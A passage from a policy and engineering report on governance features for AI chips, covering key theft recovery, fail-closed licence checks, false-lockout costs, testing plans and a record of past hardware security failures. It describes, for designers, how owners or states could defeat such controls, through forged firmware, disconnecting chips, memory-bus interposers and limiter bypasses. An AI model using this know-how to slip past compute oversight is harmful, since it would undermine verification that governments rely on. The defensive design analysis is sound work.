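HDCP is a copy-protection scheme that encrypts video between a player and a screen. A central authority calculated every device's keys from one master secret. In September 2010 someone published that secret, and Intel, which had developed the scheme, confirmed that it worked. The disclosure affected high-definition televisions, disc players and other equipment from many manufacturers.

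The design mistake was that the device keys were too closely related. Researchers had pointed out in 2001 that anyone with the keys of about 40 devices could calculate the master secret, so the weakness had been public for nine years. A reviewer could have caught the mistake by asking how many compromised devices would expose the rest. HDCP had a revocation list, but it did little good once anyone could create new device keys. Existing equipment couldn't switch to another master secret, and the later version of HDCP uses different cryptography.

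A chipmaker could repeat the mistake by calculating each chip's identity key from its serial number and one factory secret. The factory then wouldn't have to store anything for each chip, but theft of that secret would expose all 100,000 identities. Generating each key from its own independent random seed avoids this.

### Recovering 100,000 chips

If someone steals the firmware-signing key for a fleet of 100,000 chips, how much work recovery takes depends mostly on whether the chips have a usable spare key. The following estimate uses assumed speeds and supposes that, in both cases, the maker discovers the theft immediately and the owners cooperate.

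The maker signs the current firmware again with a spare key and tests it, which takes 14 days. The owners then update the 100,000 chips at 5,000 a day, which takes 20 days. If 1% of the updates fail, technicians have to visit 1,000 chips. At 20 minutes each, the visits take about 330 hours, or roughly two weeks for four people. The old key can be revoked on each chip as soon as that chip's update works.

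Without a spare, the maker has to replace the chips. This doesn't require a respin, because the maker can burn a different key fingerprint into the fuses of new chips. On the earlier assumption, new chips spend 100 days in the factory, and packaging, testing and provisioning might take 30 more. If the chips are in 12,500 servers with eight chips each, and crews can refit 100 servers a day, replacement takes another 125 days.

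| | Spare key | No spare key |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 14 days | 130 days |
| Update or replacement | 20 days | 125 days |
| Visits to failed updates | 14 days | None |
| Total | 48 days | 255 days |
| Main cost | About 330 hours of technicians' work | $3 billion, at $30,000 a chip |

The 48-day figure is optimistic, since even the first fixes for EntrySign took longer than that. The 255-day figure depends on the factory having free capacity, which is unlikely for advanced AI chips. The old chips would also remain useful to anyone with the stolen key, so inspectors would have to watch the chips being destroyed.

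A government might keep the old chips running and rely on their firmware fingerprints. This could work for reporting features if the chips were in constant contact with a server. It would not restore a licence check, because forged firmware could ignore the licence even if someone noticed the forgery.

The other keys need different remedies. If a thief takes one chip's identity key, the maker revokes that chip's certificate and replaces the chip. If the certificate key is stolen, the maker can create a new one. It can then recertify the existing chips without touching them if the factory audit left a reliable list of their public keys. At 100 signatures a second, signing 100,000 certificates takes about 17 minutes. Inspectors then have to stop trusting the old key and get the new certificates from a server. Without the list, inspectors would have to visit the chips to find out which ones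 were real.

Replacing a licence-signing key is easy if the chip stores the public key in updatable firmware, though the authority must then reissue every licence. If the public key is in the fuses, the two cases in the table apply.

### Why haste does most damage here

Provisioning can't finish until almost everything else has, because the factory needs the final stepping, the final boot ROM and a settled list of fuses. A late respin can change all three. Once they are final, the chips may otherwise be ready to sell, so each day spent on the keys directly delays the launch.

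A chip with a test key starts, runs AI models and signs reports that a test server accepts, so a team under pressure can postpone installing the real keys without any visible harm. PKfail shows how easily a temporary key stays in place when one company supplies it and expects another to remove it. A chipmaker that leaves packaging and provisioning to contractors needs to make one person responsible for confirming that the test keys are gone.

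A trial on a few dozen samples will also miss many faults. If a station mishandles one chip in 1,000, for example by recording a certificate against the wrong serial number, a trial of 50 chips has a 95% chance of missing the fault. Production of 100,000 chips would then create about 100 faulty records, and each could make a compliant owner look like a smuggler. A trial of 3,000 chips would have a 95% chance of showing the fault and, at 30 seconds a chip, would take 25 hours on one station.

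The trial takes little time, but it can waste expensive chips because burning a fuse is permanent. The same wrong setting on all 3,000 chips could ruin accelerators worth $90 million. The maker can reduce this risk by rehearsing with test keys on first silicon, then provisioning 50 production chips and checking every fuse and certificate before it continues to 500 and then 3,000. Chips that pass can go to customers. The full-volume trial also has to use the contractor's real stations, network and staff, because a rehearsal in the maker's laboratory would not reveal the contractor's mistakes.

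## False lockouts and behaviour on failure

A governance feature can fail in two ways. It can let a violator keep computing, or it can stop or slow a fully compliant chip, which is a false lockout. A mistake in a chip's certificate record can bring suspicion on an honest owner, and if the chip also checks a licence, the same mistake can stop it from working.

Designers have to choose between these errors whenever the feature can't determine whether the chip should run. The licence server may not respond, the chip's clock may have lost power, or a health test on the random-number generator may have raised a false alarm. In such cases, a fail-open chip keeps working and a fail-closed chip stops.

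### Why licence designs fail closed

Makers of ordinary products often prefer them to fail open, so that customers don't suffer for the maker's faults. But failing open doesn't work against an owner who can cause the failure. Ansari describes schemes in which the authority withholds the licence signal from chips that smugglers have diverted to another country. If those chips failed open, the smugglers could keep them running by disconnecting them from the network, because a chip receives no signal whether the authority withholds it or the network is disconnected.

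Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, starts from the same problem, that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place. In his design, each block's usage allowance therefore starts at zero when the chip powers on, and the block halts its part of the chip unless a valid licence adds to that allowance. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposes a version for existing chips that would also disable any chip without an unused licence.

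This choice locks out some compliant owners. Suppose that 100 chips in a fleet of 100,000 are smuggled, and that 1% of the others lose contact with the licence server each month. If every chip stopped as soon as it lost contact, the 100 smuggled chips would stop, but so would 999 legitimate ones each month. If 99% of lost connections are restored within two weeks, a two-week delay would cut the false lockouts to about ten a month.

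Petrie's design also creates more opportunities for a fault. Because each block controls something essential, one block that halts wrongly can make the whole chip's results faulty. If a chip has 10,000 blocks and should suffer at most one false lockout in ten years, each block must run for an average of 100,000 years without halting wrongly. The designers could let the chip work around a few halted blocks, but an attacker could exploit the same workaround.

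### Always and never

The designers of nuclear weapons controls faced this dilemma decades ago. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* requires that a weapon always detonate on its target when the President authorises it, and never otherwise. Sandia National Laboratories' *Always/Never*, about a documentary on the subject, explains that the Kennedy administration wanted more assurance that nobody could use weapons shared with NATO allies without the President's consent. Sandia developed coded locks called Permissive Action Links for this purpose. The military resisted such features, according to a summary of the film by The President and the Bomb. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness.

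For the "never" side, the department limits the chance of a detonation before the weapon receives its enabling and arming signals. In normal conditions, the limit is one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime, and in an accident it is one in a million. The switches that guard the firing circuit fail closed, so a switch that receives the wrong pattern of pulses locks in the safe position. Modern weapons have two independent switches, so if one fails, the other still protects the weapon. But both must work for the weapon to detonate when the President wants to use it, so the second switch also adds a way for it to fail.

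A government could copy the practice of writing down a separate limit for each kind of error, but it should check how often the lock has to open before copying the numbers. A weapon's lock has to open for use at most once, whereas a chip that renews its licence daily has to succeed 1,825 times in five years. A fleet of 100,000 such chips would make about 180 million renewals in that time. A rate of one wrongful refusal per million renewals would cause about 180 false lockouts, and a rate of one per billion would probably cause none.

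### Choices between running and stopping

Designers can soften a lockout in several ways, but most of them also help an attacker.

| What the chip does when it can't decide | Effect on a compliant owner | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps working | None | Unlimited use, by blocking the check |
| Stops at once | Loses work whenever something breaks | A way to shut down someone else's data centre by cutting its network |
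| Works for a grace period | None, if the repair comes in time | Use until the period ends, or for ever if the attacker can restart it |
| Slows down | Slower work, possibly across a whole job | Use at reduced speed |
| Only reports the problem | Questions from inspectors | Full use until somebody acts on the report |
| Waits for a human override | Delay until an official responds | An official to deceive, bribe or put under pressure |

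Petrie recommends licences that last for days, to give operators time to restore communication or carry licences to the site on storage devices. But his blocks lose their allowance when the power goes off, so a storm that cut both power and network would leave a data centre with no grace period. After the network came back, 100,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each would need a billion new licences. Issuing them at the 100 signatures a second assumed earlier for reissuing certificates would take 116 days, and finishing in an hour would require about 280,000 signatures a second. Storing the allowance in permanent memory would avoid this, though reviewers would then have to check that an owner couldn't restore an old value.

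Slowing the chip is the newest of these ideas to be developed in detail. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests that an expired licence could slow a chip instead of shutting it off. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), Ma, Forzani and colleagues describe how a chip could do this by limiting its access to its fast memory. They criticise full shutdown as disruptive and a single point of failure. In their simulations of an Nvidia A100, some limits cut performance by up to 80%.

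How much each limit slowed the chip depended heavily on the workload. Shrinking the shared cache slowed the stage in which a language model reads its prompt by up to 80%, but hardly affected the stage in which it writes its answer. Delaying access to the cache slowed the writing stage but hardly affected the reading stage. A chip would therefore need several limits at once, because an owner could otherwise choose work that a single limit barely slows. Even an 80% cut leaves a violator with a fifth of the computing power, so five slowed chips might do the work of one unrestricted chip.

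Human override works for isolated faults but fails when 100,000 owners' chips stop on the same morning, unless the official can issue one emergency licence for the whole fleet. That licence would be the most attractive one to steal.

For a licence check, a long grace period with an early alarm is probably the best compromise. If a licence lasts 28 days and the chip tries to renew it daily, a failed renewal alerts the operator about four weeks before anything stops. A smuggler would gain up to 28 days of use, which is only 1.5% of a chip's five-year life. But a state that broke a treaty with its entire fleet could do a lot of training in 28 days, so a treaty would probably need a shorter period and more staff on call.

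### What one stopped chip costs

A false lockout is expensive because companies train large models synchronously. Each GPU computes its share of a step and then exchanges results with the others. None can continue until the exchange is complete, so one stopped chip leaves all the rest waiting. The operators have to replace the chip, rebuild the connections and restart the job from its last saved state.

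Ordinary faults already cause many restarts. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model. *MoFa* (2025) reports that the cluster had 16,384 GPUs. At the same rate per GPU, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have about 47 interruptions a day.

More recent figures, also from Meta, differ. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) estimate one failure every 18 minutes at that size, or 80 a day. But their job on about 32,000 GPUs had only 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. If each server holds eight GPUs, that equals about 29 a day for 100,000 GPUs.

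If each chip wrongly stopped once every ten years, false lockouts would add about 27 interruptions a day in a fleet of 100,000. Salpekar and colleagues found that a synchronous restart takes up to ten minutes at this scale, so the fleet would lose about four and a half more hours of training a day. The figures in the table are based on every restart taking the full ten minutes and no two overlapping.

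| Basis for ordinary failures | Failures a day | Time spent training | Time spent training with 27 lockouts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer 32,000-GPU job, scaled up | 29 | 80% | 61% |
| Llama 3, scaled up | 47 | 67% | 48% |
| Estimate for 100,000 GPUs | 80 | 44% | 25% |

Even if each chip faulted only once in ten years, restarts would take up almost a fifth of the day. The locked chips themselves would add little to the loss, since only about 55 would be missing at any time even if each stayed out of use for two days.

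Better training software shortens the stalls. Salpekar and colleagues divide the cluster into replicas, so a failure takes only one replica offline while the others continue. This cuts the stall to about three minutes, and the 27 lockouts would then stall training for about 6% of the day. But a government can't assume every owner has such software.

Slowing a chip by mistake may do more harm than stopping it. The Llama 3 paper notes that a single slow GPU can hold back thousands of others. If operators took an hour to find a chip running at a fifth of its normal speed, the job could lose 48 minutes, compared with ten minutes for a restart.

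### Testing for rare lockouts

To show that false lockouts are rare, engineers run many chips with valid licences and count the failures. If there are none, the earlier formula for stress tests gives the required running time. For 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per chip per year, the test requires −ln(0.05) / 0.1 = 30 chip-years, which a thousand chips would reach in 11 days. If one chip failed, the test would require about 47 chip-years, or 17 days with the same thousand chips.

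The test is harder to pass than it looks. A design that locks out each chip once in ten years on average has only a 5% chance of getting through 30 chip-years without a lockout. To have a 90% chance, it would need to lock out each chip only about once in 280 years.

Because 27 lockouts a day is so disruptive, a government may prefer a limit of one a day across the fleet, or one per chip every 274 years. Showing that the feature meets this limit would take about 820 chip-years of testing. A thousand chips would need ten months, which is too long for a hurried project before launch, but a deployed fleet of 100,000 would need only three days. The maker could therefore ship the feature in report-only mode, record each time it would have stopped a compliant chip, and switch on enforcement only once the count was low enough. The licence check would not stop violators during the trial, but the maker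 would find the mistakes without interrupting anyone's work.

The test plan should set a minimum number of licence renewals, restarts and firmware updates, as well as a minimum number of running hours. If the faults occur during renewals, testing chips that renew once a day will take a long time to find them. Thirty chip-years of daily renewals amount to about 11,000 renewals, which 1,000 chips renewing every ten minutes would complete in under two hours.

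### Faults that strike every chip

These calculations all assume that chips fail independently, so they don't cover a fault that stops all the chips at once. If every chip depends on a certificate that expires in 2036, testing 1,000 chips in 2027 reveals no more about what will happen at expiry than testing one.

Clock rollovers are similar. A 32-bit counter of milliseconds overflows after 49.7 days, so an 11-day test would miss the overflow however many chips it included. Systems that store the time as a signed 32-bit number of seconds since 1970 reach their limit in January 2038. Changing the licence-signing key can also lock out every chip that hasn't received the new key.

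Engineers can find the date faults by testing with simulated dates. They list when each certificate and licence expires and when each counter reaches its limit. For each date, they set the clock to just before it, let it pass, and check that the chip still attests and renews its licence. Testing 40 dates at two hours each would take one bench 80 hours. The servers and the inspectors' software need the same simulated date, because the fault may be in them. The test also needs open samples, since an owner mustn't be able to change the date on a production chip.

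Server faults need different tests. The team should disconnect the licence server for longer than the grace period, then reconnect it and measure how quickly the whole fleet recovers. It should also make a test server refuse valid requests, since wrongful refusals can do more damage than a server that doesn't respond.

A fault shared by many devices can appear in them at different times. Salpekar and colleagues attribute an increasing number of failures in their storage drives to one firmware bug that left the drives unable to accept new data. A maker that treated each failure as an isolated defect could miss the common cause.

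### Chromecast's expired certificate

A global outage of Google's Chromecast, a small device that plays internet video on a television, shows how an expiry date can disable products years after launch. TweakTown's *Google responds to global Chromecast outage with 'don't do this' warning* (2025) explains that each device holds a key and a certificate installed at the factory, and that apps use an intermediate certificate to check that Google made the device. Bitdefender's *Chromecast chaos* (2025) links the outage to an intermediate certificate that expired on 9 March 2025, after ten years. Apparently nobody had renewed it.

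The fault affected the second-generation Chromecast and the Chromecast Audio. Google (2025) announced on 11 March that it had found the cause, began sending out a fix on 13 March and said the problem was solved on 17 March, eight days after the expiry. Owners who had tried a factory reset couldn't set up their devices again until they got a new version of Google's phone app, which reached everyone on 20 March. Google didn't say how many devices stopped working.

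A test with the date set to 10 March 2025 could have revealed the Chromecast fault at any time in the previous ten years. Caliptra's long-lived device certificate avoids this problem for the chip itself, but a maker still has to check every other certificate that inspectors rely on. A seven-day grace period would have been slightly too short to cover the Chromecast failure, which is another reason to prefer several weeks.

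### Microsoft's wrong answers

In August 2007, Microsoft's Windows Genuine Advantage service, which checked whether copies of Windows were legitimate, began to reject genuine ones. According to Microsoft's *So what happened?*, someone had accidentally sent unfinished code to the live servers before they had received a related encryption upgrade, so they declined valid requests.

Microsoft had designed the service to fail open, so every copy of Windows would pass if the servers were down. This didn't help, because the servers were running but returned the wrong answer. Customers who failed the check lost some visual effects, a feature that speeds up the computer, optional updates and part of their protection against malware.

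Microsoft reversed the change within 30 minutes. This fixed the activation of new copies but not the validation of existing ones, and Microsoft didn't have the monitoring to notice that validation was still failing. The failure lasted almost 20 hours, from about 3.30 p.m. on Friday until 11.15 a.m. on Saturday, and affected fewer than 12,000 systems, according to Microsoft's *Windows Genuine Advantage (WGA)* (2007). Erris's *WGA Meltdown Blamed On Human Error* quotes Michael Silver, an analyst at Gartner, as saying that a system that isn't totally reliable "really should not be so punitive".

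A reader who commented on Microsoft's post asked why the company hadn't taken the servers offline, since every copy would then have passed. A licensing authority could use that remedy if its chips had a grace period that a refusal from the server didn't cancel at once. For a mass refusal, the chips could wait for a second, independent server to confirm the answer. The authority should keep a way to take its servers offline ready and test it. Before any server update, it should also send requests from a few known-good chips to confirm that they still pass.

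### AMD's stuttering security module

A security function can also slow down a computer without stopping it from running. AMD's processors offer a firmware version of the TPM attestation chip. On some computers, it caused pauses of one to two seconds several times a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD Issues Fix and Workaround for Ryzen's fTPM Stuttering Issues* (2022). The firmware TPM was using a slow memory chip on the circuit board, and the rest of the computer sometimes had to wait while it did.

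BetaNews' *AMD confirms system stutter problem for Windows 10 and Windows 11* (2022) reported AMD's confirmation of the stutter on 9 March 2022, after months of complaints. AMD expected the first updates in early May, and owners then depended on their motherboard makers to supply them. The problem affected systems with processors from Zen+ to Zen 3, but AMD did not say how many.

Such a pause is a nuisance for a person playing a game, but it would be much worse in synchronous training. If each of 100,000 chips paused for two seconds five times a day, the 500,000 pauses would be spread over about 4,300 steps of 20 seconds each. Almost every step would contain a pause, which could make the whole job about 10% slower. Engineers could catch this by running the same job for several days with and without the governance feature enabled, and comparing the longest delays as well as the averages.

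A feature with too many false lockouts may end up governing fewer chips. Most affected users turned off the TPM requirement in Windows 11, according to Tom's Hardware, and owners of governed chips would have the same motive to turn off the feature. Some might buy other chips instead. *The Open-Weight Paradox* warns that false positives can push users towards ungoverned alternatives.

### How a treaty partner might read a mass lockout

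In late 2025, hundreds of Porsches in Russia stopped working after their satellite security modules lost their connection, according to The Moscow Times' *Hundreds of Porsche Owners in Russia Unable to Start Cars* (2025). ThaiCERT's *Porsche outage in Russia highlights security risks in connected vehicles* (2025) explains that a lost connection could automatically immobilise the car. The alarm therefore failed closed. heise online's *Porsche in Russia* reports that the cause was unknown, and that Porsche said it wasn't responsible and other markets were unaffected. CarExpert's *Hacking fears as Porsches being bricked in Russia* (2025) cites speculation that the failure was deliberate, along with an acknowledgement that no evidence supported this.

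If an expired certificate stopped 100,000 American-made chips in China on one morning, it would look to Beijing like a deliberate shutdown. During a dispute over Taiwan or trade, Beijing might retaliate before engineers had found the cause, and it would have little reason to believe an explanation that came only from the maker. If the chips failed open instead, they would keep running, but Washington would suddenly stop receiving reports from them and might suspect that China had begun a forbidden training run.

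The two governments can prepare for this by keeping a shared calendar of every expiry date, so that Chinese engineers can run the simulated-date tests themselves. They can also agree on an emergency licence in advance and store signed copies in China, each usable once and valid for a few weeks. China could then restart its chips without asking the United States, and the United States would know the most that China could gain by misusing the licences.

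Staggering certificate expiry dates across batches of chips would also help. Petrie recommends using different licence-signing keys for different batches to limit the damage from a theft, and the same division would limit the damage from an accident. If the maker split the fleet into 20 batches with expiry dates a week apart, the first forgotten certificate would stop 5,000 chips instead of 100,000, and the engineers would have a week to renew the next one.

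## The security record of hardware features shipped under pressure

Governments and chipmakers have shipped several hardware features that limited what owners could do or reported what their machines were running. Many of these features failed. A failure doesn't prove that the engineers were rushed, and makers rarely publish their schedules, so each case needs separate evidence about the schedule and about the flaw.

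### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted ordinary phone calls. The US government feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. Blaze (2011) writes in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the National Security Agency (NSA) "hurriedly" drew up plans for an alternative, and that AT&T agreed to put a government-designed chip called Clipper in its product. The government announced Clipper in April 1993.

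Clipper encrypted each call with a strong cipher but let the authorities decrypt it. At the start of a call, the chip sent a 128-bit access field containing its 32-bit serial number, an encrypted copy of the call's 80-bit key and a 16-bit checksum. Investigators could use the serial number to get what they needed from two escrow agencies to decrypt the key. To stop users from leaving the field out, the receiving chip would not decrypt a call until it had accepted the field.

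The receiving chip couldn't tell whether the copy of the key was genuine, because it didn't have the secret needed to decrypt it. It could check only a 16-bit checksum, which has just 65,536 possible values. A user could therefore use trial and error to find a fake that passed, then make encrypted calls that no wiretap could read.

Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found this mistake with a prototype card that contained a related chip. He sent his paper to the NSA in April 1994, a year after the announcement. A reviewer could have found the mistake from the design alone, by counting the possible checksums. Repairing it would have been harder, because the serial number, key and checksum filled all 128 bits. A longer checksum would have needed a new format and almost certainly new chips.

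NIST (1994) replied that Clipper still met its basic objective of secure communications that police could lawfully tap. According to an article archived by the digital-rights group EFF, AT&T said its phones differed from the prototype because users couldn't reach the access field. That restriction might deter an ordinary caller, but a state that wanted to defeat a governance feature would open the machine.

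Clipper is the only one of these cases with direct evidence of haste, and that evidence is weak. It is one word in a recollection that Blaze wrote 18 years later and called idiosyncratic. If the NSA started only after AT&T's announcement, it had at most 16 months. But Blaze doesn't say haste caused the short checksum, and designers with plenty of time might have chosen 16 bits to keep the field compact. He thinks the scheme would have failed even with a better checksum, because the database of keys was a tempting target and encryption hardware cost more than software.

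### Nvidia's mining limiter

Nvidia's mining limiter is the closest commercial precedent for a governance feature that slows a chip. In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying graphics cards that Nvidia wanted to sell to gamers. On 18 February, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced that the new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed. The card went on sale a week later.

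AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* warned that miners would have to defeat only one driver to remove the hash rate limit from every card. According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060*, an Nvidia spokesman answered that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and its firmware prevented anyone from removing the limiter.

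The handshake didn't help when Nvidia itself released a faulty driver. In March the company released a driver for developers without the complete limiter, according to *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021). The news was out by 16 March, 19 days after the card went on sale. Nvidia said that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it, but people had already copied it. The cards accepted the driver because its signature was genuine, and it had no expiry date.

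Some other checks in the driver still worked, and the driver ran on Windows, whereas industrial miners preferred Linux. Even so, Nvidia could not undo the release. It would have caught the mistake beforehand if it had measured mining speed with every signed driver, including those for developers. The makers of a governed chip need to run the same kind of test on every firmware release, because a valid signature shows only who approved the code.

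Nvidia then put an updated limiter in almost the whole series. NiceHash, a mining-software company, announced in August 2021 that it could restore 70% of full mining speed, and later that it could restore full speed, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*. The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022) dates the full bypass to May 2022. Two later models had a third version of the limiter, and NiceHash restored 90% of full speed on those, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

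Nvidia hasn't published the limiter's development schedule. Smith describes it as a response to a mining boom that had begun about six months earlier, so the first version may have been rushed. But the later versions also failed, even though Nvidia had more time and knew how people had attacked the first one. The incentive to defeat the limiter probably mattered more than any rush. Smith estimated that a card without the limiter could earn about $5 a day, and a company that found one bypass could offer it to every owner.

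### Three generations of AMD's SEV

Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV are much more mature products. SEV, which Google reviewed, protects virtual machines. SGX, which Intel introduced in 2015, protects single programs in a similar way. AMD has released several versions of SEV, which makes it a useful test of whether more time and experience remove the flaws.

In the first two versions, SEV and SEV-ES, each chip signed its reports with one fixed key. An owner who broke any old firmware version could take that key and forge reports for all later versions, so an update couldn't restore trust. AMD redesigned the keys for the third version, SEV-SNP, which first appeared in its Milan server processors.

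In the new scheme, the boot ROM starts with a secret seed and runs it through a hash function repeatedly. Each firmware release has a version number v from 0 to 255, and the number of hashes is

number of hashes = 255 − v

Firmware version 10 gets a value hashed 245 times, and version 11 gets one hashed 244 times. Anyone with the version 11 value can hash it once more to get the version 10 value, but nobody can reverse the hash to go the other way. Old firmware therefore can't produce the signing key of newer firmware.

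The scheme fails if anyone obtains the original seed. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, obtained it from a Milan processor using only software. AMD had stopped firmware from reading the most sensitive fuses but had not properly stopped it from writing to them. Shen and Qin combined this mistake with a firmware decryption flaw in the boot ROM that AMD had briefly acknowledged in 2021. With the seed, they could forge a report for any firmware version.

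Researchers told AMD about the boot ROM exploit in January 2026 and about the fuse mistake in April. Milan chips were in use by 2021, so the fuse mistake went unnoticed for about five years. An update can't change a Milan chip's boot ROM or make a stolen seed secret again. AMD's redesign already assumed an attacker who could run code on old firmware, so a reviewer could have found the mistake by listing every fuse that such code could write to.

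Each version of SEV fixed a weakness in the previous one but had an unprotected path of its own. Other protected-computing products have had similar problems. A timeline on Unmitigated Risk, a personal blog, lists successful attacks on SGX, SEV-SNP or Intel's newer TDX in every year from 2023 to 2025. Nothing published about these products suggests that their makers rushed them.

### The memory-bus attacks of 2025

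A server processor encrypts the data it sends to its memory modules. In 2025, university researchers showed that someone with physical access could defeat this protection by putting a small device, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot.

- Battering RAM came from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham. It affects both SGX and SEV on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory, and the device costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven.
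- WireTap came from Georgia Tech and Purdue University and breaks SGX on DDR4 servers. Keysight (2025) puts the cost of the devices for these two attacks at $50 to $1,000.
- TEE.fail, published in October 2025 by many of the same researchers, extends WireTap to the newer DDR5 memory. It works on Intel's Xeon 6, according to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), and can extract secret keys from both TDX and SEV-SNP, according to SecurityWeek.

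*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the same design choice. The processor always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way, so someone watching the memory can recognise a value when it returns. The later server version of SGX was weaker in this respect than the older version for consumer PCs, which changed the encryption with every write and resisted this kind of attack.

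A full repair needs a different encryption circuit and therefore new chips. Intel says an integrity check in its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors gives extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but TEE.fail works on those generations.

The stolen attestation keys matter most for AI governance. SecurityWeek reports that an attacker could use them to run AI work on Nvidia GPUs without the protections customers believe are in force. A state could do the same to hide a training run from inspectors. These attacks target the server's processor because an AI accelerator's fast memory is inside its own package, which has no slot for an interposer. A governance feature would therefore be safer if it didn't depend on the server processor's reports.

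Intel and AMD both responded that physical attacks were outside their threat models, and neither planned a fix for TEE.fail, according to SC Media. Intel had published the limits of its server encryption in 2021, so the exclusion was deliberate. Battering RAM's researchers told both companies about the attack in February 2025.

Excluding physical attacks from the threat model is defensible for a cloud customer. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the technology, explains that the customer has to trust whoever hosts the machine not to attack the hardware. It treats the attacks as confirmation that physical access belongs outside the threat model, but adds that AMD has begun to narrow the exclusion. *TEE Anchor* notes that machines in a closely guarded data centre are harder to attack physically.

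Intel suggests that data-centre owners prove which machines they control, so that customers can judge how well those machines are physically protected. Under a treaty, the guards would work for the state that might attack the machines. An inspector would learn from the proof only that the machine belonged to the state under inspection.

A government in a hurry is likely to choose existing attestation hardware, as with Fleet Intelligence. It should first check that the maker's threat model covers attacks by the machine's owner.

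### Nvidia's Tegra boot ROM

Nvidia's Tegra processors powered the Nintendo Switch games console and many other devices. Their boot ROM had a recovery mode that accepted data over USB without checking that the data would fit in the memory set aside for it. According to NIST's *CVE-2018-6242*, someone with physical access could use this flaw to run unverified code.

The Register's *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one* (2018) explains that Nvidia could make small corrections to the boot ROM in the factory but not afterwards, so it could not fix the vulnerable consoles already sold. Kate Temkin, the researcher who reported the flaw to Nvidia, had planned to publish the details on 15 June 2018 but released them in April after another group made the flaw public.

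fail0verflow's *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit* comes from another team that found it independently and called the bug "so obvious" that several people had discovered it. Sending the recovery mode inputs of the wrong length, an ordinary negative test, would have caught it before tape-out.

The flaw was at least two years old by then. Nvidia's TX1 module, which contains an affected generation of Tegra, came out in November 2015, according to Naked Security. The flaw may be much older, because Toradex's *Information about NVIDIA® Tegra USB Recovery Mode Vulnerability* (2018) lists modules with two earlier generations as possibly affected. Nvidia's *Security Notice* (2018) says that the Tegra X2, launched in 2016, and later chips do not have it. No public evidence shows that Nvidia wrote the original code in a hurry.

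### From shipping to disclosure

The table gives the time from a date when the product was on sale or in use until someone reported the flaw to the maker or the public. For Clipper, the period starts with the announcement, and for the YubiKey, with certification. The table includes SinkClose, a flaw in AMD processors in which a security lock failed to cover an old compatibility feature. Intel (2026) says the affected products go back to 2006.

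| Product or flaw | Mistake | Start | First report | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Ryzen 3000 | Constant "random" numbers | 2019 | 2019 | Weeks |
| Nvidia's mining limiter | Unlimited driver | February 2021 | March 2021 | 19 days |
| YubiKey FIPS | Predictable bits | June 2018 | March 2019 | 9 months |
| Clipper | Short checksum | April 1993 | April 1994 | 1 year |
| AMD Zen 5 | Too many zeros | 2024 | 2025 | Over 1 year |
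| Tegra | Unchecked length | 2015 or earlier | 2018 | At least 2 years |
| PKfail | Test keys | 2012 | 2016 | 4 years |
| SGX on servers | Repeating encryption | 2021 | 2025 | 4 years |
| Taiwan's identity cards | Health tests off | 2006–07 | 2012 | 5 years |
| ROCA | Predictable primes | 2012 or earlier | 2017 | 5 years |
| AMD Milan | Writable fuses | 2021 | 2026 | 5 years |
| EntrySign | Published key | 2017 | 2024 | 7 years |
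| EUCLEAK | Timing leak | 2010 | 2024 | 14 years |
| SinkClose | Incomplete lock | 2006 | 2023 | 17 years |

The median is about four years. The true figure is probably higher, because the table includes only known flaws. A flaw in a 2021 chip that nobody notices until 2035, for example, is missing from it.

The flaws found most quickly were found because of specific circumstances. AMD's constant random numbers stopped some computers from starting, and miners had a financial reason to test each new driver. With Clipper, the NSA gave Blaze the prototype and let him publish what he found. A government that wants to learn about flaws before it relies on a chip could likewise give samples to outside researchers and let them publish their findings.

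### Does haste cause the flaws?

Haste could leave more flaws in a finished chip in two ways. Tired engineers might make more mistakes, or a shorter review might miss more of them. If a design contains N flaws before review and the review finds a fraction r of them, then

flaws in the finished chip = N × (1 − r)

For example, if a design has 20 flaws and reviewers find 60% of them, the chip ships with eight. If the maker skips the review, the chip ships with all 20, even though the engineers made no more mistakes.

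The cases here provide almost no evidence on whether haste raises N. Only Clipper has any direct evidence of a rush, and carefully developed products failed too. Repeated certification missed EUCLEAK, and TDX 1.5 still had vulnerabilities after Microsoft's review. Some hurried products have presumably worked well, but researchers rarely publish papers about limiters that held.

Researchers also look harder for flaws in popular products. If two chips each ship with ten flaws, and researchers find five in the popular one and one in the other, the popular chip will look five times worse. Chips with a governance feature would be examined unusually closely, so they might get a bad reputation even if their makers did better work than average.

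A proper test would compare rushed and unrushed products that researchers had examined equally closely. If 50% of rushed products and 30% of the others had a serious flaw, a study would need about 90 products in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Nobody appears to have assembled such a sample, and doing so would be difficult because makers keep their schedules confidential.

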